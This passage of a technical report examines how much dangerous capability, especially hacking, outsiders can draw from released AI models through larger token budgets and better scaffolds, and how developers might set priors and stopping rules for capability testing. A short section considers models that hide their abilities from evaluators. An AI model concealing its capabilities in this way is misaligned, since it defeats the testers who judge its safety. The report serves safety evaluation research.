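| Zhu, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold | 0.7 months |
| Zhu, same model | About 10% | 0.1 months |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | None |

Zhu's same-model figure is probably the closest estimate for the main expense in run-time compute, because testers have to run the model that is up for release. The 13-fold fall comes from switching to cheaper models that reach the same score, which testers can do only for supporting work such as writing tasks and grading answers. None of these estimates covers salaries or delay. If delay costs $5 million a month, cutting the other $100,000 in costs by a factor of 13 would save enough to cover about half a day more testing.

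Attackers have more freedom to switch between models because they care only about the result. They can use cheap models for routine steps and save the expensive one for the hard parts. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford capabilities that were once prohibitively expensive. So a claim that a capability is out of reach for someone with $1,000 to spend can become false even if the model hasn't changed.

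Suppose an attacker can afford 100 attempts at $10 each. To put a 5% upper limit on this attacker's chance of success, testers need to run about 6,000 attempts without a success, which costs $60,000. If the price of an attempt falls 13-fold over the next year, the attacker can afford 1,300 attempts, and the upper limit based on the same test results rises to 48%. Restoring the 5% limit takes another 72,000 attempts without a success. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can wait to run them at the new price, for about $55,000, and add safeguards if one succeeds. A developer that publishes the weights can't take the model back, so it has to run them before release at the current price, for $720,000.

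## How much capability has been found after release

Better methods and falling prices both let attackers do more with a model that hasn't changed. A developer that clears a model is assuming that nobody will later find a method good enough to overturn the test result. One way to judge that assumption is to look at how much more capability people got out of earlier models after the first tests. Researchers agree that these gains used to be large, but disagree about how much remains to be found in a model that a competent company has already trained to work as an agent.

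Each gain is a difference between two set-ups, so a weak first test makes the later gain look large. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with Naptime is an extreme case. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who describe Naptime for Google's Project Zero, explain that the original test put a whole program in the prompt and required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning allowed. When they reran that test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt and 20% with twenty. With Naptime, it scored 71% with one attempt, so the tools and the room to reason helped much more than repeated attempts.

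Small details of the set-up mattered too. The Naptime prompt didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 26% to 72%. Some of the apparent gain from Naptime was an artefact of the benchmark. On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo went from 16% to 76% with Naptime, but some of the problems had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 55%.

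### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a programming test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a new prompting method performs as well as one trained with five times the compute, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

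Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some were above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting it to think step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold for programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
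| Generating 100 answers and using a trained checker to choose one | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many organizations that could never train such a model can afford. They suggest leaving a safety buffer for improvements of this kind.

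Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Their survey probably overstates the typical gain, because inventors usually test a technique where they expect it to work and seldom publish the ones that fail. The gains can also be very narrow. Training a model on human examples and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. Nobody knew how large the gain would be from combining the techniques.

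In March 2024, METR separated what a developer's own training adds from what outsiders can add afterwards. It built agents on successive versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then raised this to 38% by adding better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step.

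OpenAI's training had therefore added 25 or 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Each success rate has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true gain from METR's work could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so it may have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved it. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and few of its test tasks resembled dangerous ones. OpenAI may have done less to improve the model on dangerous tasks,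 which would leave more room for others to improve it there.

METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold. A later "gain" can therefore come entirely from replacing a badly chosen scaffold.

### More computing power for the same model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) group improvements by source, leaving out those that come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from using more computing power at run time. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning, and asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. This is a position paper and argues from examples. The best measurements are of inference gain and come from AISI.

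McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. In the main experiment, every model had the same simple scaffold and could submit more than one answer. In half the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right.

The table compares the budgets that published evaluations typically use with the much larger ones that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

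| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
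| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are almost flat. TerminalBench looks flat only because the budget hardly grew, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. Its rate of improvement is close to FrontierMath's, although the 9.2 figure is a long extrapolation from a short stretch of data.

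All ten models that AISI tested on 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens, meaning that they gained at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

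AISI also reports the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the newest models' estimated time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon for them.

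Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. Across the past year's models, AISI estimates that the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A budget large enough to show nearly everything last year's model could do may therefore miss much of what this year's can do. According to McFadyen and colleagues, newer models do better mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, and less because they use fewer tokens for the same work. This is a problem for a developer who tests on a small budget, because the hardest tasks are the most likely to be dangerous and the first on which a model runs out of tokens.

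These results have several weaknesses. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Even without that feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. This scoring is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit worked, but more generous for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

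The gains are also relative to typical published token budgets. A developer that already gives its model 50 million tokens per hacking task before release has found the capability that a budget of that size reveals, and has missed only what a larger one would reveal.

### Better scaffolds for the same model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds, each run with the same five models, on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold was a loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another made the model write a complete plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

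On the harder questions, the gap between the best and the worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on these questions than the two weaker Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organized the work. Subtracting the worst of three noisy scores from the best also tends to exaggerate the difference.

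In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. After adjusting for the benchmark and the cost of each run, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost. With the cheaper scaffold, an attacker whose budget had covered 100 attempts at a task could make about 10,000.

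The effects were uneven. One scaffold made every model that Gundlach and colleagues examined cheaper and more accurate on a set of scientific tasks. On the questions that Starace used, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Most of the comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a worse baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better. Many of those scaffolds were built for a single benchmark and may work less well on others. The data also can't show whether scaffolds have improved over time.

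The main evidence that little is left to gain from better scaffolds comes from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of effort into these coding agents, and each company has optimized its agent for its own models. If scaffolds still add much, these two should beat the general-purpose scaffolds that METR uses.

Claude Code and Codex did not outperform METR's own scaffolds in its tests. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance, and Codex with GPT-5 did so in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. METR cautions that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its tests leave the agent alone. It found signs of this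 problem, such as GPT-5 ending its runs by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests why the returns might be small. It hypothesizes that success rises steeply with the first few elements of a scaffold, such as a command line and a way to edit files, and then levels off. It cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reaches about 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Starace cites an earlier result on the same benchmark, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The newer model's higher score with so little scaffolding fits the view that developers have trained into their models much of what scaffolds used to provide, although newer models are also better in other ways.

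### Outsiders' hacking systems

Few published cases compare a developer's own release tests with what an outsider achieved later, and the closest is GPT-5. In its August 2025 release tests, OpenAI rated GPT-5's hacking ability as similar to that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and GPT-5 couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. A week or so later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that they had put GPT-5 into their company's automated system for finding security flaws, and the system's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The system also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

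The title overstates what the comparison shows. XBOW kept its platform and replaced a combination of Claude and Gemini models with GPT-5. The figures therefore measure how much better GPT-5 was than those models inside the platform, not how much the platform added to GPT-5. XBOW also sells the platform. The result still casts doubt on OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI's tests had placed o3 level with GPT-5, but de Moor and Ziegler had had little success with o3. A test can therefore miss an advance that appears only in a better scaffold. OpenAI had allowed for this, warning that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

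A 2026 dispute concerned models that were already public. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort then tested whether small, cheap models could recognize two of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Given the relevant piece of code and some context, all eight models recognized the first flaw. One fully explained the second, which was subtler. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, argued that most of the value lies in the system around the model.

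If so, anyone with a good enough scaffold could already have found such flaws. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models had received hints about where and how to look. When Semgrep, another security company, gave public models the right files and tools but no hints, none of them found either flaw. Fort also reported that most of the small models flagged a flaw in the corrected code too, which makes their success on the faulty version weaker evidence. AISLE later built a scaffold that narrowed the search automatically, and reported that cheap models using it found the first flaw again, but did not claim that they found the second.

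It is also hard to know which model someone tested. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview, and that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Someone who compared the two sets of results without knowing that they came from different versions could mistake an improvement in the model for a gain from better elicitation.

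Criminals and governments have the same opportunities as security companies. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. They add that a scaffold spreads freely once its design is known, unlike the weights of a proprietary model. Finding a gain may take a great deal of skill, but many others may then be able to copy it without that skill.

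### Assets that testers don't have

A developer can't measure some of its model's headroom, however long it tests, because that headroom depends on resources the developer lacks. Goemans and colleagues give the examples of knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens, and government expertise in nuclear physics. In the search model, the developer's detection rate for such capabilities is zero, so they belong to the fraction q that every available test misses.

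The possible size of asset gains is mostly guesswork, as Goemans and colleagues accept. They cite Davidson and colleagues' survey as evidence that specialized data can improve performance by as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. The survey did find gains that large from carefully cleaned technical data, but they were in mathematics and came from combining the data with a majority vote over many answers. They are little evidence of what a model could do with secret information about weapons.

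Only a few actors hold such assets, so a developer can leave out the gain from them if its claim is about lone attackers, but not if it is worried about hostile governments.

### How much is left to find

The evidence that little headroom remains consists of both METR experiments, the flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro, the minimal scaffold's 74% and the small gap for GPT-5.5. Most of it comes from programming, a skill that AI companies sell and train for intensively. METR raised this problem in 2024, when it warned that dangerous skills might be further from what OpenAI had optimized for.

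The evidence for large headroom comes mainly from hacking and hard mathematics, where the models AISI tested kept improving as their token budgets grew. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because METR mostly varied the scaffold on software tasks, while AISI kept the scaffold simple and varied the budget. A new scaffold could well add nothing to a model's coding ability while twenty times as many tokens greatly extend the same model's hacking ability.

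The evidence on scaffolds conflicts. Starace found gaps of up to 28 points and METR found no clear difference, probably partly because they used different baselines. Starace measured from the worst of three scaffolds, while METR compared each product with whichever of METR's own two scaffolds seemed to suit the model better in preliminary measurements. A careful tester would also try several scaffolds and keep the best, so METR's comparison is the better guide to what outsiders could add after good testing. Starace's is more useful for estimating how much a developer could miss by testing with only one scaffold.

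For hacking, the evidence suggests that models can do substantially more than evaluators find with the budgets they commonly use. There is much weaker evidence on how much capability remains beyond what a developer's best efforts find. None of these studies measures a later gain in a model's ability to help make biological weapons. The flat result on HealthBench is not reassuring, because answering medical questions has little in common with planning laboratory work. McFadyen and colleagues also suspect that the scaffold or the grading may explain that result.

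The published cases are also a poor basis for estimating p, because they give a poor idea of how often large gains occur. XBOW and AISLE had commercial reasons to publicize a success. An outsider who spends a month on a model and finds no new capability usually publishes nothing, though METR's null results are an exception.

Companies may be slow to notice a gain after release. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), their safety frameworks already call for strong scaffolds in testing, but the main trigger for a new round of tests is training. If someone publishes a much better scaffold six months after a release, the developer may have no scheduled reason to test the model again. The paper proposes keeping a model fixed and giving it a series of better scaffolds, from no tools to the ability to write and keep its own. At each step, testers would check whether the model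 completes tasks it never could before or only completes the same ones sooner. Completing new tasks would show that an earlier claim that the model lacked a capability was too strong, while faster solutions would matter mainly for claims about attackers with small budgets.

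## From past gains to a prior on hidden headroom

The 10% value of p in the running example is a placeholder. A real developer has to defend its figure, and would naturally start with the record of gains after release. If the developer knows how much people have typically improved similar models, and how far its own model is from the danger threshold, it can estimate the chance that someone will close the gap. The calculation is easy, but almost every number in it is open to dispute.

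### The calculation

The developer first chooses a reference class of past cases that it considers similar to its own. It puts the gains from those cases on a common scale, such as the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used, and fits a distribution to them. Then it measures how far the model falls short of the threshold on the same scale. The share of the distribution above that shortfall is p.

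Suppose hidden headroom follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the median be 3x and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm be 1, so that about two-thirds of cases lie between 1.1x and 8.2x. (About 14% lie below 1x, which we can read as no headroom.) If the danger threshold is 10x away,

p = 1 − Φ(ln(10/3) / 1) = 1 − Φ(1.20) ≈ 11%,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. With a log standard deviation of 1.5, p is about 21%.

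| Distance to the threshold | p if log standard deviation is 1 | p if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 30% | 37% |
| 10x | 11% | 21% |
| 30x | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| 100x | 0.02% | 1.0% |

At 10x, the choice between 11% and 21% hardly matters. Both are above the 5% clearing threshold, and with a known detection rate of 1 per month, the higher figure lengthens the search only from 7.1 months to 7.8. But at 30x, a developer who had to decide now would clear the model at 1.1% and restrict it at 6.2%. The further the model is from danger, the more p depends on the spread, which the developer has to estimate from a handful of very large gains. If the developer has only ten past cases to fit, the standard small-sample correction raises the 11% to 14% and the 1.1% to nearly 3%.

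The distance to the threshold is also uncertain. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on dangerous tasks, and every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies a model's odds of success by four. A model that succeeds on 20% of tasks has odds of 1 to 4, so it would need 10x the training compute to reach the threshold. But if the 20% comes from 10 successes on 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 11% to 33%, and the compute needed ranges from 31x down to 3x. Allowing for this uncertainty raises p from 11% to about 15%.

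An explicit probability at least avoids a sharp cutoff. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical rule under which a score above 25% is a cause for concern, and questions whether anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. In the calculation above, a difference that small barely changes p.

### Which past cases count

Any model belongs to many classes of past cases, and different classes give different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. With a log standard deviation of 1 and a threshold 10x away, a class with a median gain of 1.5x gives a p of 3%, and one with a median of 6x gives 30%.

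The published record could support either median. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5x, while METR found that its own work added little to a model OpenAI had already fine-tuned well. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. The survey compared models with and without each technique, but a developer today has usually applied step-by-step reasoning and tool use before testing. The right reference class is therefore gains over a competent developer's own tests, made by actors like the stated one, within a stated time after release. Very few published cases qualify. The developer can widen the class to get more cases, but each addition resembles its own situation less.

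The choice of class also determines what evidence p already includes. If the class consists of gains over finished release tests, p is the probability after tests of that kind have failed to find the capability, so the developer shouldn't lower it again for the same failures. Only elicitation beyond what was normal in the past cases counts as new evidence.

A small past gain may also reflect a small effort. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast a much narrower gap between a simple scaffold and the best public ones on the hacking benchmark Cybench than on programming. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had tried to raise Cybench scores. A developer who took the narrow gap as evidence of little headroom in hacking would make the same mistake as a tester who stops too early.

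### Where the premises are weak

Researchers publish techniques that work, so a prior built from published gains can overstate the risk from a model near the danger threshold and understate it for a model far away. Suppose true gains have a median of 3x and a log standard deviation of 1, but nobody publishes a gain below 2x. A log-normal curve fitted to the published cases will overestimate the typical gain and underestimate the spread, because the low end is missing. For a model 10x below the threshold, the curve gives a 17% chance that better elicitation would close the gap, when the true chance is 11%. For a model 30x below, it gives 0.5%, when the true chance is 1.1%. The remedy is to record failures as well as successes, as AISI's elicitation protocol has its researchers do. A shared register that lists attempts before their results are known would do the same across organizations.

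Benchmarks also differ from dangerous tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

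So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a real benefit. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and the models date from mid-2025. Many participants also struggled to get correct DNA sequences out of the models, which a more skilled actor might have managed. Benchmark gains are still of some use, but the trial means that the developer also needs to estimate how much a gain on the benchmark changes what people can do. Repeating such trials with a few models of different strengths would provide that estimate. The US standards institute NIST makes a similar but narrower distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The developer needs the second kind of accuracy to estimate the distance to a danger threshold.

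Gains may not transfer even between benchmarks. AISI calls current elicitation methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks". In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the same change to an agent's instructions raised average scores in all four configurations of one puzzle benchmark and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but had only small, mixed effects on command-line tasks. The developer can allow for this by estimating a separate gain for each domain, if someone has tried the same technique in several domains.

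Gains from different techniques don't simply multiply either. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a 2024 analysis by Lifland, Becker and Campos, estimates total compute-equivalent gains for five kinds of technique: 169x, 161x, 45x, 44x and 16x. Their product is about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues instead counted the largest gain in full, raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on, then multiplied the results. This gives about 45,000x. Replacing 0.6 with 0.3, which they also consider defensible, gives about 1,200x. They chose 0.6 largely by judgment, and in the one combination they could check, the gains from two scaffolds on a question-answering benchmark multiplied almost perfectly. Testing every combination of techniques on one fixed model, which they say would be conceptually simple, would settle much of the uncertainty about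 how gains combine.

Finally, newer models may differ from those in the record. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at each level of training compute, then checked whether the next quarter's models stayed within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models above the limit was within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics, the limit kept rising. The score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data.

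A developer who used the data available in 2022 to rule out hidden mathematical ability would have been badly wrong, although the same method would have worked fairly well on most of the other benchmarks. Developers should therefore assume a wider spread for skills that new training methods are changing quickly, and refit the distribution when too many new models exceed the old limit. Zhang and colleagues studied mostly open-weight models on ordinary benchmarks, so nobody yet knows which pattern dangerous skills follow.

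### Forecasts

A reference class of finished cases is little help in predicting next year's techniques. Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast these by adding up the gains available at each date. They estimated a tenfold compute-equivalent gain per year, with a range from 10^0.6 to 10^1.6 depending on how well techniques combine. At that rate, a model that is 10x short of the threshold on release would cross it after a year, or after 7.5 to 20 months across the full range. The forecast puts an explicit time limit on any claim that a capability is absent, which matters most for a developer that publishes the weights and can't withdraw them.

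They ask readers not to take the number too seriously, with good reason. They adjusted each gain to an "average task", which they admit is ill-defined, roughly by counting a technique that helps with one of five kinds of task at a fifth of its value. Rising spending on run-time compute inflates the trend, while the omission of techniques they couldn't measure lowers it. They simply expected the two errors to cancel. The trend must also flatten at some point, since no scaffold would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

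They came to doubt compute-equivalent gain as a unit. When extra training compute hardly improves a score, a modest improvement from a new technique converts into an enormous compute-equivalent gain. Measuring the headroom and the distance on the same task partly corrects for this, because a flat curve inflates both. Lifland and colleagues prefer to forecast performance directly.

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict a public chatbot rating, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. The method's typical error on past data was about 9.5 percentage points. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. Anyone can check these forecasts because they include dates and numbers. A minimal scaffold has since reached about 74% on SWE-Bench Verified,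 which suggests that the 54% forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because they left out the growing use of run-time compute.

### Expert judgment

According to the OECD, structured expert judgment grew out of the need to supplement sparse or missing evidence, and the evidence on hidden headroom is similarly limited. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a common procedure called IDEA. Each expert studies the background and makes an estimate alone, with written reasons. The group discusses the differences, each expert revises in private, and the organizers combine the results without requiring agreement. To reduce overconfidence, the experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) give their lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the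 true value lies within that range.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware, given the hardest Cybench task that its AI model could solve. The chance without a model was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with one that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

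These are probabilities of harm given a capability, so they help to estimate L more than p. To estimate p, the developer would have to ask how likely it is that a team with, say, $1 million and six months could take this model past the threshold. The developer should also test the experts on past models where the answer is known. If their 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, correcting for this widens a log standard deviation of 1 to about 1.6 and raises p at a distance of 10x from 11% to 22%. Some researchers replace the panel with language models, which is cheap, but *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which the models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's.

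### A second team, and a record of declarations

The developer can hire another team instead of asking experts whether one could do better. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five well-regarded open-source programming agents, all running GPT-4o, on the same 300 problems. The best agent solved 147, and all five together solved 184. A developer that hired only the strongest team would thus have missed a fifth of the problems the group solved, although some of the difference comes from having five attempts instead of one.

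The overlap between two teams' findings can also be used to estimate how much both may have missed. Suppose one team gets a model to complete 40 dangerous tasks, and a second team, working independently, gets it to complete 30, including 24 that the first team also found. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30 tasks, a sensitivity of 80%. If that rate holds for all the dangerous tasks the model can do, there are 40/0.8 = 50 of them. The teams found 46 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. If the teams share the same ideas, however, their findings will overlap more than those of independent teams, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

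METR has proposed making such checks part of every evaluation. The evaluators would state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. Later, a second team would try to beat their result, and someone would compare the projected performance with what agents built on the model achieved.

Over time these declarations would form the missing reference class, with failures recorded as well as successes. But the class would grow slowly. If second teams challenged 20 declarations and overturned none, a developer who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. That is just below the clearing threshold for a $1 billion loss. For a $10 billion loss, the threshold is 0.5%, so the developer would need about 200 challenged declarations with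 none overturned. Declarations shouldn't count if the model was nowhere near the capability threshold or if nobody seriously tried to overturn them.

### Pooling the evidence

A hierarchical model lets a developer combine many small records without assuming they are all alike. It treats each domain's typical gain as a draw from a distribution shared by all domains, and estimates the typical gains and the shared distribution together. The fewer cases a domain has, the more its estimate depends on data from the other domains. Luettgau and colleagues built their software at AISI for this kind of problem, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, such models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark.

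If the variance of 1 in the headroom example is made up of 0.25 between domains and 0.75 within them, the estimate for a domain with n past gains puts a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/n) on that domain's own average and the rest on the overall median of 3x. The records below are invented.

| Domain | Past gains | Weight on own record | Pooled median | p at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Nine, median 6x | 75% | 5.0x | 22% |
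| Biology | One, of 1.5x | 25% | 2.5x | 8% |
| A new domain | None | 0% | 3x | 11% |

If the developer took the single biology result as the median for that domain, p would be 1.4% and the developer would clear the model. Pooling gives 8%, because one small gain is weak evidence that biology differs from the other domains. Pooling can also include a level for models, so that the estimate for a new model draws on results from its predecessors. Hong and colleagues used this approach to predict the effect of language models on a laboratory task that they hadn't tested. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is wide because they had data on only five tasks.

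Borrowing between records is only as reliable as the links between them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) can combine nine agent benchmarks because some models and scaffolds appear in several of them, but it warns that a prior can't replace missing links. If no one has measured gains on both hacking and laboratory work with the same models, the biology row above reflects an assumption that the two domains are similar. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously pools within each domain and treats the domains as independent.

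### Which source for which risk

For hacking, a developer can build a prior mainly from past gains and the results of second teams, because attempts are cheap, a program can check whether an exploit worked, and outsiders have incentives to publish improvements. For biological weapons, there are few past gains and each physical trial takes months, so the developer has to rely on expert judgment, check it against the few trials, and keep a wide spread in any pooled estimate. Judging what a government could do with secret data requires experts who know what such data contain.

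None of these sources works well for a model that hides its abilities. The record contains only the capabilities that somebody eventually found, so a capability that stayed hidden counts as a case with no headroom. A second team that triggers the same concealment will confirm the first team's result, and the experts have hardly any past cases to learn from. For this risk, the developer may be able to defend only a range of values for p.

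## Stopping when no single prior can be justified

A developer that can defend only a range of values for p has no single expected loss to minimize. Decision theorists call it ambiguity when the evidence supports a set of probabilities without singling one out. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies the opposite, so no single probability of black explains both.

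*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories of beliefs like these, which a Bayesian prior can't quantify. To apply some of the rules to the running example, suppose one group of experts puts p at 0.1%, another puts it at 20%, and the developer has no good reason to prefer either figure or anything in between. The 5% clearing threshold lies inside this range, so the experts disagree about what to do as well as about p.

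### Deciding now

The most cautious of the common rules is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived in 1989 from a short list of conditions on preferences. If C is the set of probabilities, u is utility and f is an action, the developer picks the f with the highest value of

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

In terms of losses, the rule picks the action whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. Clearing the model could have an expected loss of $200 million, and restricting it costs $50 million, so the developer restricts it. Only the top of the range, 20%, affects this choice. Further testing updates every prior in the range, and after about 1.6 months of failed elicitation the 20% has fallen to 5%, so the developer could clear the model.

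The uncertainty aversion condition makes the rule cautious. It requires anyone who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing hedges against not knowing the probabilities.

Maxmin gives no weight to how plausible the 20% is. The rule in Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, does. The developer puts a weight μ on each prior, calculates the expected utility under each, passes the results through a function φ, and averages them:

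V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(f)])].
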